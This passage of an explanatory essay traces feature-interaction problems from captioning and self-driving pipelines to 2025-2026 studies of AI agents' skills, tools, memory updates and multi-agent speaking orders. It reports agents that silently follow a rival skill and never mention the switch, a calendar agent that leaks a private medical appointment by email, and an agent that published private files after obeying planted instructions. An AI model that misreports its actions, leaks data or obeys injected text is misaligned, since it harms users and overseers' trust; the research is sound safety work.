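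The three separate gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 from making all the repairs together, so on average, improving the components improved the whole system. But while correcting only the detector's object words raised the share of satisfactory captions to 69.1%, correcting only its activity words lowered it by 0.7 points, to 57.1%. The language model sometimes couldn't fit a correct activity into a sensible sentence, and wrote captions like "A woman holding an office". The drop is only seven photographs in a thousand, which is weak evidence by itself, but the individual captions show how correcting a word can make a caption worse.

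### Why a tax return is different

Kästner and colleagues contrast the captioning system with a tax program in which one part calculates income, another calculates deductions, and a third writes the return. For any valid input, each part's output is either right or wrong. If the deductions are wrong only because the income was wrong, the fault is in the income part.

Correcting one part of a tax program can also make a result worse. Suppose the program overstates both income and deductions by $1,000. The errors cancel, so the taxable amount is right. If a programmer corrects only the income, the taxable amount becomes $1,000 too low. But the programmer can find the remaining error by checking the deductions against the tax rules, and the return will be correct once every part is correct. In the teddy bear case, the engineer has no rule for finding the next fault. Captions that mention a person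 are often right, and the language model is supposed to prefer likely sentences.

Developers instead judge a learned model by its average score on a set of test examples, and they expect some wrong answers. They may accept 30% accuracy on a hard task and find 99% too low on another. If every part of a system is correct for every input, the whole system is correct, but an engineer can't work out a system's average accuracy from the average accuracy of each part alone. Suppose three models each handle 90 of 100 cases correctly, and the result is right only when all three are. If they all fail on the same ten cases, the system is right 90% of the time. If no two fail on the same case, it is right 70% of the time. In a system where a later model can make up for earlier mistakes, accuracy might exceed 90%.

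The average may also measure the wrong thing. Fang and colleagues scored captions with BLEU, which counts the words and phrases a caption shares with human-written captions. Their system scored 29.1%, while human captions scored 21.7%. But when people compared the two, they judged the system's caption as good or better only 34% of the time.

### Better depth, worse car detection

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fixes That Fail* that retraining the later models whenever an earlier one changes does not always solve the problem. They studied a system of the kind a self-driving car might use, in which one model estimates distances from a pair of cameras and other models use the estimates to find cars and pedestrians.

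The distance model measures how far each point shifts between the left and right images. Nearby points shift more. The researchers trained a new version that reduced the average error in these shifts from 1.28 to 1.21, then retrained the detectors to work with it. But the score for detecting cars in three dimensions fell from 39.91 to 38.75, out of a possible 100.

The new version had a lower average error because it was more accurate for nearby points, but it was less accurate for distant ones. Beyond 20 metres, the error rose from about 1.1 to about 1.2. Most cars are fairly far away, so accuracy at close range matters least for finding them.

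Pedestrian detection got worse for another reason. The researchers tested it only within 20 metres, where the distance estimates had improved, yet one detector's score fell from 34.42 to 27.64. They had trained that detector on pedestrians at every distance, and the noisier data on distant people probably made it harder to learn what a person looks like. When they left pedestrians beyond 20 metres out of the training data, the new distance model raised the score from 30.53 to 34.20.

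Wu and colleagues also describe a case in which two models feed a third. An update can make one of the first two more accurate but also make its answers identical to the other's. The third model then loses whatever information only the old version supplied.

They note that improving an earlier model often helps the later ones. The car detector scored 68.06 with perfect distances, so better estimates do eventually help. The loss in car detection was small and was measured on only one set of driving images.

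### How new the problem is

Kästner and colleagues don't think learned models create a fundamentally new problem. Most ordinary software also has only informal or incomplete specifications, and a better description of each part may not help, as with the two plugins that rewrite the same blog post. But programmers can usually write a missing specification when they need one, or at least negotiate what it should be. For a learned model, they can write only a partial one. They might require every caption to be short, or a car to recognise obvious traffic lights whatever its other components do.

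People divide large systems into parts because nobody can understand the whole at once. They know the divisions are imperfect, but the result usually works anyway. Kästner and colleagues therefore recommend planning for interactions by testing the whole system, limiting what the parts can exchange, and deciding in advance how to combine conflicting outputs.

In the captioning system, the ranker already does this last job. Engineers can write a rule for a car that takes the lowest acceleration requested, whereas the ranker learns from examples how to choose among the language model's sentences. It could learn, for instance, to give lower scores to sentences that mention people if the language model often mentions people who aren't in the image. But Nushi and colleagues warn that when engineers tune one component to suppress another's mistakes, correcting those mistakes can cause new failures.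 The ranker would still give those sentences lower scores after engineers fixed the language model, at least until they retrained the ranker.

### The models in Baidu's Apollo

Kästner and colleagues ask how engineers can build reliable systems from many models if three already cause trouble. They point to Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, and count 18 models in a diagram of it. Peng, Yang and colleagues published the diagram in *A First Look at the Integration of Machine Learning Models* (2020), where they counted 28 models in version 5.0. The counts probably differ because the diagram groups models that do the same task, such as the four that detect obstacles with cameras.

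Ordinary code connects the models and supplies some of the missing specification. Apollo reads a traffic light roughly as follows:

1. A map indicates whether there should be a light ahead. If so, a model looks for it in the camera image and draws boxes around possible lights.
2. Ordinary code discards impossible boxes, such as those with a negative area, and boxes that overlap others by 60% or more.
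3. Another model, chosen by the shape of the light, estimates the probability of each colour. If none is above 0.5, the code treats the colour as unknown.
4. A tracking program compares the result with recent ones. It can fill in a missing colour, and it applies rules such as that a yellow light does not turn green in the next moment.

The rules in steps 2 and 4 work like the properties of telephone features. They catch impossible answers but not plausible wrong ones, such as a red light that the model reads as green from the start. Peng and colleagues also found that Apollo's automated tests ran only 21.5% of the lines of code. Apollo's developers said they had put extra effort into testing perception, the part that interprets sensor data, but coverage there was still low.

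The code connecting a learned model to an application can cause failures even when both are well designed. *Run-Time Prevention of Software Integration Failures of Machine Learning APIs*, by Wan and colleagues, examines applications that call ready-made models through under-specified interfaces. Such an application misbehaves if it cannot handle the form of the model's answer. An adapter that converts the answers at run time could prevent some of these failures.

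### One model instead of several

Developers can also train a single model to go from input to final output instead of dividing the task. Kästner and colleagues point out that machine learning doesn't require breaking a problem into the small parts that people need. Developers divide a task among models mainly to build in what they know about it, or to reuse models they already have. In driving, researchers have trained single models that output a steering angle from raw sensor data.

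The two designs competed in a 2015 image captioning contest. *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2016) describes Google's entry, in which one neural network turns the image into a list of numbers and another turns the numbers into a sentence. Google trained the two networks together to make the human captions as probable as possible. Its entry tied for first place with Microsoft's three-part system. Judges rated 27.3% of Google's captions and 26.8% of Microsoft's as at least as good as a human's. Neither design showed a clear advantage, though the comparison was imperfect because Google had combined 15 trained copies of its model.

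Training the image and language networks together adjusts how the image network processes images, based on the captions the system produces. Before Google's developers did this, the image network had learned only to classify objects, and its output may have left out details such as colour. Afterwards, the system began to write captions like "A blue and yellow train". But when the developers trained both networks together from the beginning, errors from the untrained language network permanently ruined the image network, so they had to train the language network first.

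A single model also has no intermediate list of words for an engineer to read or correct, so the repair experiment by Nushi and colleagues would not work on it without changes. Wu and colleagues note that joint training is often impractical when different companies own the models or when thousands of later models depend on the same earlier one.

### Captions and driving since then

The three-part captioning system is now obsolete. For *MONET* (2026), a large collection of captioned images, researchers prompted some models with only "Describe this image". In *CapArena*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) found that the best models matched or surpassed people at writing detailed captions. These models still have parts. *VisionPangu* (2026), for example, joins an image encoder adapted from one model to a separately made language model, then trains the combination end to end.

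The modular design lasted longer in self-driving systems. *Moving Forward* (2024), a review of the field, described the modular approach as still common and used Apollo 9.0 as its example.

Captions have improved, but there is still no full specification of a good caption. When Cheng and colleagues had different people judge the same 400 pairs of captions, the judges agreed 78% of the time. The researchers attribute the disagreements to honest differences over which parts of an image matter. *CAPEval* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) found that which captions are better also depends on what they are used for. The researchers trained other systems on captions from ten models. Systems that answer questions about images did better with captions that covered more of the picture, while systems that generate images did better with captions that made fewer false statements.

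*Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument about components built on large language models. It says developers should specify both what a component should do and how to check its output. There has been some progress, since many models can now produce output in a required format. But a format constrains only the syntax of an answer, so a caption that mentions a nonexistent blender can still satisfy it.

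## 2025 and 2026: interactions among the skills, tools and memories of AI agents

The captioning system ran its three models in a fixed order, whereas in an AI agent a language model chooses each step. It reads a request, picks an action such as opening a file or sending an email, reads the result, and continues until it determines that the task is done. It also reads instructions, mostly in ordinary English, written by other people who may never have heard of each other.

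### How an agent is assembled

The software around the language model, which engineers call the harness, determines what the model sees, what it remembers and what it can do. It has four main kinds of component:

- A prompt gives the model standing instructions.
- A tool performs one operation, such as sending an email.
- A skill is a package of written instructions, and sometimes scripts, for a kind of task, such as preparing a software release.
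- Memory holds facts and lessons from earlier tasks.

*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent skills, compares a tool to a system call and a skill to a library routine. A skill can use several tools in sequence and includes conditions for when to start and stop.

AI agents often get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that makes it easy to connect an agent to outside services. In *Tool-space Interference*, Easterbrook and Payne describe a Microsoft analysis of 1,470 MCP servers, the programs that offer these tools. They use "tool-space interference" to mean cases where adding a reasonable tool or agent makes the whole system worse at its tasks.

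Skills also come from several places. A team keeps some in its project, each developer has personal ones, plugins add more, and some projects copy whole collections. In *One Skill Too Many*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed what Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, would load in 20,947 public repositories. They estimate that nearly one in four skills is installed alongside another that does the same job.

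Claude Code loads skills in two stages. The model first receives each skill's name and up to 1,536 characters of its description. It opens the full instructions only after choosing a skill that seems to fit. If two skills do the same job, the model therefore has to choose between them before reading the instructions in which they differ.

### Skills that fail alone

The formal definition of a feature interaction requires each feature to work when added alone. Skills often don't meet this condition, although they help on average. In SkillsBench, a test that several of these studies cite, carefully prepared skills raised agents' task completion rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. But Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, note that the skills lowered the completion rate on 16 of 84 tasks.

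To find out why, Dong and colleagues ran the same task with the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, and changed only the skill. They attributed a failure to a skill if the agent passed without it or with a similar one. After removing duplicates and doubtful cases, they had 125 failures. They also had 182 cases where the agent passed but used more time and text than in the comparison run, and at least one of the two more than doubled.

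Only two of the 125 failures came from applying a skill to the wrong kind of task. In 86, the skill was on topic but led the agent to implement a requirement wrongly, to leave one out, or to run out of budget before it finished. One task asked for net exports as a percentage of GDP. The agent divided net exports by GDP without multiplying by 100, so its answers were 100 times too small. In another task, the skill contained an example document-search program with adjustable settings. The agent followed the example and left out the setting for choosing a language model, which the task required.

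The researchers searched for failures among thousands of possible comparisons, so their counts do not measure how often skills do harm. A difference between two runs can also be due to chance, since a language model may succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. Still, the failures suggest that checking whether a skill suits the topic is not enough, because nearly all the harmful skills would have passed that check.

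### Two skills for one job

Yan and colleagues tested what happens when a similar skill is added to one that works alone. They ran each of 312 pairs of similar public skills on three models. Before the runs, they picked up to three requirements from the installed skill that could be checked in the output and that a capable model would not meet without the skill.

One project had a skill called "checkpoint" for saving a note about unfinished work. Its instructions forbade any change to git, the system that records versions of the code.

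1. With only this skill installed, the agent saved the note and left git alone.
2. The researchers added a similar skill with the same name, in a folder called "checkpoint-2".
3. The agent used the new skill and committed the work to git.
4. Its final reply did not mention which skill it had used.

The agent completed the task both times, so a test of task completion would have passed both runs.

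Across all the pairs, adding a similar skill reduced use of the installed skill by 19.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 points for an unrelated skill. Task completion did not drop, but among requirements that only the installed skill contained, the share met fell by 5.6 points. This average is small because most runs still used the installed skill. When the agent opened the rival first, it missed more than a third of the requirements it had met with the installed skill alone. When the rival replaced the installed skill, the agent's final reply named it in only 0.9% of runs. A smaller test on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, produced a similar drop in use.

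In 97% of the runs where the agent opened the rival first, it had not yet changed any file when it did so. Yan and colleagues therefore wrote a small program that blocks the first attempt to open the rival. The model then switched to the installed skill in 96% of cases. Like the precedence tables in telephone switches, this works only if somebody has already decided which skill should take priority.

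Blocking a competing skill also discards anything useful it would have contributed. Razmara, Azizi and Aryashad (2026), in *One Skill Takes Over*, asked whether a model could follow both skills when given the full text of both. They wrote 16 pairs of skills with six rules each, and a program checked every rule. One pair covers commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to changes in code.

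| Relation between the rules | Skill A | Skill B |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | Start with "feat:" or "fix:" | Start with the ticket number |
| Shared | Include a line "Tested" | Include a line "Tested" |
| Compatible with care | Make the sign-off the last line | End with a reference line |
| Independent | Three rules, such as a line "Risk" | Three rules, such as a line "Rollback" |

A careful writer can follow ten different rules, giving up only one of the contradictory pair. The seven models in the test followed 93% to 99% of a skill's rules when it was loaded alone, but 61% to 62% of the rules when both skills were loaded. Following one skill and ignoring the other would give a similar figure of 58%, because that skill's six rules and the shared rule make 7 of 12. Depending on the model, 45% to 78% of outputs followed all the independent rules of one skill and none of the other's, although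 the model could have followed both sets.

The main cause was the worked example at the end of each skill. Each example showed a message in that skill's format alone, and the models copied one format or the other. When the researchers ended both files with a single example that followed both sets of rules, complete takeovers fell to between 1% and 15% of outputs.

Swapping the order of the files often changed which one won, but being listed first helped on some models and hurt on others. The file listed first won 74% of the takeovers on Llama-3.1-8B and 3% on Phi-4-mini. Yan and colleagues had found that order made almost no difference, but they reordered short descriptions in a list, while Razmara and colleagues reordered complete instructions.

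Telling the models which skill had priority did not bring back the missing rules. Telling them to apply both helped the two strongest models, but only about one output in five was fully correct. The best remedy was to have another model, Claude Opus 5.5, merge both skills into a single file. With that file, all seven models followed 96% to 99% of the achievable rules. The researchers planted the conflicts themselves, so the experiment does not measure how common such conflicts are. None of the seven was a leading model in late 2026.

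### Merging instructions before the agent reads them

In *SkillFusion*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of merging for larger sets of skills. They distinguish three ways instructions interfere. In a hard conflict, instructions require incompatible actions at the same point. In a soft conflict, they have competing aims, as when one skill calls for concise code and another for extensive comments. In redundancy, one instruction repeats another's requirement in different words.

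Some apparent conflicts disappear when instructions specify when they apply. One public spreadsheet skill recommends openpyxl, a Python library, for editing formulas and formatting. Another requires the agent to use only Python's standard library when auditing a workbook. The two instructions would contradict each other if they did not specify editing and auditing.

SkillFusion merges skills as follows:

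1. A language model splits each skill into single instructions, and records the type of each one and when it applies.
2. A filter selects pairs of instructions that may interfere. The language model labels each pair, and reconsiders any label it was unsure of.
3. For a hard conflict, the model writes a condition, such as openpyxl for editing and the built-in library for auditing. If no condition separates the instructions, it gives one of them priority.
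4. For a soft conflict, it writes one instruction that respects both. For redundancy, it keeps the more complete version.

Huang and colleagues used 164 small programming problems to measure the harm from leaving conflicts unresolved. They generated the skills from advice that often conflicted, such as to use as few lines as possible and to check every input.

| Instructions given to the agent | Problems solved |
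|---|---|
| One skill | 82.3% |
| Soft conflicts | 77.6% |
| Redundancy | 75.8% |
| Hard conflicts | 71.6% |
| All three kinds together | 63.1% |

Repetition caused a larger loss than competing preferences did. The three separate losses add up to 21.9 points, slightly more than the 19.2 points lost when all three kinds were present.

The researchers then gave the agent four skills and increased the total number of instructions from 20 to 140. The share of problems solved fell from 70.6% to 27.9% when the skills were not merged, and from 82.5% to 70.8% when they were. Length alone probably does not explain the gap, because in one of the programming tests the merged skill was only about 11% shorter than the originals. Still, a longer set of instructions might be harder to follow even without conflicts.

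Detecting the conflicts involved the same trade-off as filtering in telephony. Huang and colleagues began with a strict filter that compared two instructions only if they had the same type and could apply at the same time. They tested it on 300 pairs that people had labelled, 60 of which were incompatible. The table also shows how many of 5,216 other pairs each method passed on for analysis, and how well an agent with the merged skill did on spreadsheet tasks.

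| Method | Conflicts found, of 60 | False alarms, of 240 | Pairs to analyse, of 5,216 | Spreadsheet tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict filter | 36 (60%) | 5 | 612 | 47.6% |
| Compare every pair | 55 (92%) | 24 | 5,216 | 45.7% |
| Strict filter, then reconsider doubtful exclusions | 50 (83%) | 9 | 1,184 | 48.8% |

Comparing every pair found the most conflicts but gave the worst spreadsheet results. The differences in those results are small, though, and their margins of error overlap. Each false alarm causes the program to rewrite instructions that were fine. In a programming test, the merged skill kept 72% of the original requirements when the program compared every pair, and 90% with the final method.

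The strict filter missed 24 conflicts. It relied on a language model's reading of English, whereas Kolberg and Magill's telephone filter compared precise notation. Fourteen of the misses came from a wrong type or a wrongly recorded condition, and another five were conflicts between instructions of different types, which the filter never compared.

Hard conflicts were rare in skills that people had published for real use. Five public spreadsheet skills contained 160 instructions, which formed 9,488 pairs of instructions from different skills. SkillFusion labelled three of these pairs as hard conflicts, 190 as soft conflicts and 10 as redundant. The steep losses in the programming tests therefore apply to instructions written to clash. On three sets of more realistic tasks, SkillFusion scored 3.8 to 4.8 percentage points higher than a simpler method in which a model drafts a merged skill, then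 criticises and revises it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that SkillFusion mostly compares instructions two at a time.

### Updates that are safe one at a time

Some agents change their own components after a task, for example by storing a lesson in memory, revising their prompt, or adding a tool. Developers can test each change before accepting it, but changes accumulate, and one may interact with another added after it was tested.

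Zhang, Liu and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology studied these interactions in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026), using a method close to the formal definition of feature interaction. In their example, an agent has a rule that anyone in the authorised group may use the bank accounts on file. One update adds Bob to the group through the prompt, and another adds an account called BoA to memory. Together, the updates allow Bob to use BoA.

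| Bob in the group | BoA on file | What Bob can do |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Nothing, because he has no access and there is no account |
| Yes | No | Nothing, because there is no account to use |
| No | Yes | Nothing, because he has no access |
| Yes | Yes | Use the account |

Testing either update alone reveals no fault. The agent also follows its rule correctly in the last row. The result is a failure only if whoever authorised Bob did not mean the authorisation to cover this account, and neither update records what that person intended.

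The researchers ran each request in the same four configurations: with neither update, with each one alone, and with both. They called each set of four runs a panel. A panel was eligible only if the agent behaved safely in the first three configurations and did its task with each update alone. They counted a failure when the agent in an eligible panel did something unsafe with both updates and the record of its actions confirmed that the behaviour appeared only with the two together. Nobody attacked the agent or wrote an update to cause harm.

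They repeated this with sets of three updates, which need eight configurations each. For these sets, they counted a failure only if each update alone and every pair had been safe.

| Benchmark | Panels | Eligible | Unsafe only with both | Unsafe only with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 600 | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 15 of 138 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 182 | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | Too few eligible sets |
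| Agent Security Bench | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) |

The rates differ so much mainly because the researchers built the panels differently. The AgentDojo panels all used variants of one banking request, to calculate a refund, and combined one new tool with either one memory update or one of nine prompt updates. The 157 eligible panels therefore contain at most ten different pairs of updates, which the researchers had chosen to fit the task. For Agent Security Bench, they took updates that an agent had made during one task and tried them on every other task for the same agent. The agent may never have used many of those combinations. The researchers had also discarded any set of updates in which one update alone made the agent use its new tool on the original task. Agent-SafetyBench had only 11 eligible panels, so one more failure would have raised its rate by nine percentage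 points.

Zhang and colleagues state that they were not estimating how common such failures are in deployed systems. All their results come from one language model, Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025 that is much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. A stronger model might avoid using the new tool when a request does not call for it, but it might also be better at combining two updates and acting on them, so it is hard to guess whether it would fail more or less often.

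Khoshmanesh and colleagues claim that three-way interactions are extremely rare. Zhang and colleagues found 18 failures that involved three updates and that testing every pair of updates would have missed. The 15 of these on AgentDojo came from at most nine different sets of three updates.

The researchers also built a run-time checker that examines actions involving updates likely to interact. It reduced the 43 two-update failures to three while checking between 20% and 34% of actions.

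### A private appointment in an email to colleagues

Tools can also interact when an agent has only a few of them and nobody has changed anything. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, including Kästner, 2026) describes an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The agent has one tool for listing events, one for changing an event and one for sending email.

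1. The user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, from 12 to 1 the next day.
2. The agent lists the events and finds a work meeting with Bob at 12.
3. It offers to move the meeting to 3, and the user agrees.
4. It moves the meeting and emails the people involved. The email reveals details of the appointment.

The harm comes from information passing from the calendar, through the language model and into an email. Each tool works as intended, and no attacker is involved.

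Doshi and colleagues argue that having another model read each outgoing message and stop the sensitive ones only lowers the risk. That model might fail to recognise a sensitive appointment from its title, or might block a harmless message. They propose instead to label tools by whether they can read, write or run programs, and data by whether it is confidential and whether it comes from a trusted source. A program outside the agent then intercepts every tool call and applies four kinds of rule.

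| Kind of rule | Example for the calendar |
|---|---|
| Block | Private data may not go into an email |
| Must | After changing an event, email everyone attending it |
| Allow | The first such email to each person needs no approval |
| Confirm | The user has to approve including private information |

These rules apply to data flows, so developers do not need a list of tools that interact badly. The existing rules cover a new tool that writes to the outside world as soon as it has a label. Bocovich and Atlee's rules for cars had the same advantage.

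The rules can still interact. Doshi and colleagues mention a cautious policy that blocks all email once the agent has listed the user's events. But the agent normally has to list events to find a clash, and another rule requires it to email the attendees after it moves a meeting. With both rules in force, it could not finish its job. A developer could avoid this conflict by hiding the details of unrelated events before the agent writes the email.

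The researchers tested the idea by modelling the agent in Alloy, a language whose analysis tool searches every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The tool quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the model left out the rules, but found none when it included them. With the rules in place, the agent could still move a meeting and notify people.

This guarantee covers only the model. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules in a working agent. The guarantee also assumes that the labels are right, and a company can vouch for the labels on its own tools but not for those on tools from an open market. Data are also hard to track inside an agent, because everything a tool returns is added to the text that the language model reads, and any later email might draw on it. If the program treats all of that text as private, it will block many harmless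 messages, but if it tries to estimate which parts affected a message, it can miss a leak.

### Which agent speaks first

Some systems divide a task among several agents that read each other's messages. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) examined 944 problems reported in 21 such projects. The most common problems were in coordinating the agents and carrying out their steps. In one case, a managing agent passed on structured data where the receiving software expected plain text. The developer who reported this suggested enforcing a common format.

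A wrong format usually causes an error that somebody notices, but a bad speaking order may not. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which four agents assessed 5,760 artificial loan applications. The agents used the same language model but had different roles (regulator, data scientist, risk manager and consumer advocate). Each agent read the application and everything the earlier agents had written, and the last one made the decision. The researchers tried all 24 orders.

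With a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, the share of loan applications approved ranged from 36.4% to 95.4% depending on the order. With the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, it ranged from 71.5% to 93.2%. The applications and the instructions for each role were identical every time.

*When Order Matters* (2026), a study of debates between agents, explains that order has this effect because each agent reasons from what the others have already written, so a different order changes the discussion. In the loan experiment, approvals tended to be fewer when the risk manager spoke first. But changing the order also changed which agent made the final decision, so the ranges do not measure the first speaker's influence alone.

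Bajaj and colleagues argue that larger models make such effects stronger, but their figures for speaking order suggest the opposite, since the range shrank from 59 points to about 22. A 22-point difference would still matter a great deal to applicants. The models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may behave differently.

The researchers also had the four agents judge each application independently and a fifth combine their answers. This removed the effect of speaking order, but with the small model the system approved 98.3% of all applications, including about 95% of those with low credit scores. With the large model, it approved 81.7% and still distinguished between stronger and weaker applicants.

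## How far the telephone experience carries over to assembled AI services

The experiments with AI agents combined only a few skills, tools or roles, but some researchers have proposed larger assemblies. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes building very broad AI capabilities out of many limited services instead of one all-purpose agent. Telephone companies had already spent decades building large systems from separately developed features. Whether AI developers should expect the same feature interaction problems depends on how similar the two cases are.

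### Broad capabilities from bounded services

In Drexler's model, an AI service does a bounded task, such as translating a text, with bounded time and resources. Its client can be a person or another program, and high-level services use lower-level ones. For example, a self-driving car that talks to its passengers would combine components for vision, planning, speech recognition and interpreting what people mean. Some services develop new services, so the collection can take on new tasks even if no single part can do everything.

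Drexler relies on two old principles of software engineering to combine the parts. Modularity divides the work among parts, and abstraction lets each part depend on what the others do, not on how they do it. He also points out that each released version of an AI system can be fixed software that does not keep learning during use. Developers can then test components separately, test the whole system, and reuse reliable components in new systems.

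Like telephone features, AI components that pass their separate tests can still fail together. A component's good record in one system is also weak evidence that it will work in another. In du Bousquet's models, for example, number delivery worked in a network without call forwarding but failed in a network with it. Testing the whole system can reveal such problems, but developers need new tests whenever they combine the components differently.

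Drexler expects some problems of this kind. He writes that certain configurations of stable components could behave in harmful and unexpected ways, and that connected services might together start to act like an agent nobody intended to build. He expects developers to notice which designs cause trouble and avoid them, perhaps with help from AI. He thinks this is easier than controlling a single powerful agent that modifies itself. It may still be hard. He lists the conditions for harmful emergent behaviour among topics that need research.

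Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, doubted that AI services would be easy to combine, because many tasks do not divide cleanly. To write his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind. He could not see how one service that understood the ideas would work with another that wrote the essay. He also argued that if people have to specify every part's role and interface, the system will perform worse than one that learns its own structure. The 2015 captioning contest gives this argument little support, since Google's jointly trained system only tied with Microsoft's three separate models.

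### The argument from telephony

The case for expecting the telephone problem to return has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Different people build AI services separately.
2. The number of combinations grows faster than anyone can test them.
3. Detection tools find only violations of properties that somebody has written down.
4. AI services have less complete specifications than telephone features.
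5. Therefore, systems assembled from AI services will contain interactions that nobody found before deployment.

Skills, tools and xApps come from many separate authors, but many services now consist of separate instructions and tools for the same model. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a forum post written more than four years after Drexler's report, criticises him for neglecting foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many tasks. It describes his report as suggesting that developers would train a new model for each task. Drexler's own update, *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, applies his proposal to large language models and keeps the idea of composing AI systems. Interactions can still occur when services share a model. In the experiments by Yan and by Zhang and their colleagues, a single model ran each task, and the conflicts arose between skills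 or between updates.

Using the same model for several services weakens one of Drexler's safeguards. He wants some services to criticise and test the work of others, and he notes that these checks depend on independent reviewers. If the same model writes a plan and reviews it, it may miss the same problem both times.

Thirty optional services can be combined in more than a billion ways, but testers need to try every combination only if a failure can depend on all thirty services at once.

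The premise that detection requires a list of what each feature should do is too strong, because some tools look for general faults such as deadlock without one. But these tools miss cases in which the features run without such faults and still produce the wrong result, such as an email that reveals a medical appointment. A weaker premise still holds, which is that a tool finds only the kinds of fault that somebody has defined.

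Telephone features were also less well specified than they may seem. Calder and colleagues call working systems notoriously poorly documented and cite Hoover and Rochefort's view that "accidental" correctness is a major cause of interactions. A feature may work at first only because of a circumstance that nobody wrote down, then fail when another feature changes that circumstance. Number delivery, for example, relied on the dialled phone being the one that rang.

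Still, an engineer could have written the missing rule for number delivery. Kästner and colleagues argue that engineers can write only part of a specification for a learned model. The premise therefore holds for services whose output is a matter of judgement, such as a summary or a caption, but it is weaker for actions. Doshi and colleagues could state precisely which data may go into an email, regardless of which model writes it.

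Together, the premises imply that testing before deployment cannot rule out interactions. The evidence that interactions exist comes from elsewhere. Among Griffeth's eight telephone features, 20 of the 28 pairs interacted, and researchers have found conflicts between the skills, updates and tools of AI agents. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, and Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, also argue formally that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together, so checking the parts alone cannot guarantee a safe system. None of this shows how common or serious the undiscovered interactions will be.

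### Telephone networks worked anyway

People kept using the telephone despite feature interactions. Many of the cases in the Bellcore benchmark would have puzzled or annoyed a subscriber without doing much harm, and Calder and colleagues thought losing a single call mattered so little that a network could end it when features conflicted. People could likewise keep using AI services if most failures did little harm and were noticed soon enough to correct the cause.

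The evidence that most telephone feature interactions were tolerable is indirect. The networks stayed in use and companies kept adding features, but neither the benchmark nor the contests measured how often customers ran into interactions or how much trouble they caused. Some interactions were clearly intolerable, such as a conflict that interferes with a call to 911.

Many of an AI agent's actions can do more harm than a dropped call. Doshi and colleagues mention agents that delete files by accident and describe a case on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in which an agent read private files and then published their contents. An attacker had planted the instructions the agent followed, but the leak required one tool that could read private data and another that could publish it. Marples and Magill's telephone manager could try a feature's response and undo it before the call continued.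 An agent can similarly draft an email before sending it, but it cannot take back one that a colleague has read.

AI developers have one advantage, as Drexler points out, because they can collect the experience of many copies of a system and then correct all the copies. If N copies are in use and developers promptly correct the cause of each new error, a particular copy has at most a 1/N chance of encountering a given error.

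Relying on customers to discover conflicts works best when they all use the same combination of services. Suppose instead that a million customers choose from a market of 1,000 services, and that each service independently attracts 1% of them. A typical customer has ten services, which form 45 pairs and 120 sets of three. About 100 other customers share any given pair, so somebody will probably discover a conflict between two services early on. But on average only one other customer shares any given set of three, so a customer who encounters a conflict that needs three services is likely to be one of the first to do so.

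Developers can correct an error only if somebody notices it. In the tests by Yan and colleagues, when a rival skill replaced the installed one, the agent's final reply almost never mentioned the switch.

### Most failures may need only a few parts

Most of the software failures that Kuhn and colleagues collected took only one or two conditions to trigger, and none took more than six. If failures of AI services follow the same pattern, testers can find most of them by trying small combinations of conditions, provided they can list the conditions that matter, recognise a failure, and rely on the results for some time.

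The studies of AI agents do not show whether the pattern holds. Zhang and colleagues found failures that needed two updates and others that needed three. They did not look for failures that needed four or more, so their results can't show the largest number of updates a failure can need.

The conditions are also harder to list than the settings of a word processor. The calendar leak required an agent that could read events and send email, and a private appointment that clashed with a meeting. A tester who tried one calendar with a clash and one without could miss the leak if neither contained anything private. When requests are in ordinary English, testers have to choose which differences to test, and the failure may depend on one they left out.

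Variable outputs make testing take more work. Suppose two services conflict in 1% of the runs that use both. A tester needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the conflict, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. At that rate, the six tests that cover every pair of ten text effects would require almost 1,800 runs. A computer can do this testing only if it can also judge the results.

Test results also go out of date. A company that uses somebody else's service may not control when a new version replaces the one it tested, and some agents change their own prompts and memory. Thirty services form 435 pairs. If one service changes, testers have to repeat the tests for the 29 pairs that include it. But if all thirty run on the same foundation model and the developer updates that model, testers have to repeat the tests for all 435 pairs.

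### AI can help write specifications and proofs

The telephone researchers had to turn feature descriptions into properties by hand. AI can now do much of this work. It can read informal descriptions, propose properties and write proofs that a separate program checks, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote them. This would solve the problem only if the properties expressed what people want and the formal description matched the system they use.

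There is some evidence for the reading part, since the language model in SkillFusion helped to find most of the known conflicts in a test set of English instructions. Doshi and colleagues show what the remaining steps might look like, although they worked through their calendar example themselves and did not test whether an AI could do it. They adapted a method from safety engineering called System-Theoretic Process Analysis:

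1. List the people the agent affects. For the calendar agent, these are the user and everyone else who attends the events.
2. Write down what each of them values and how they could lose it. The user values privacy, which a leak would violate. The others value prompt news of changes, which could arrive late.
3. Work out what behaviour could cause each loss, and decide which losses are important enough to prevent.
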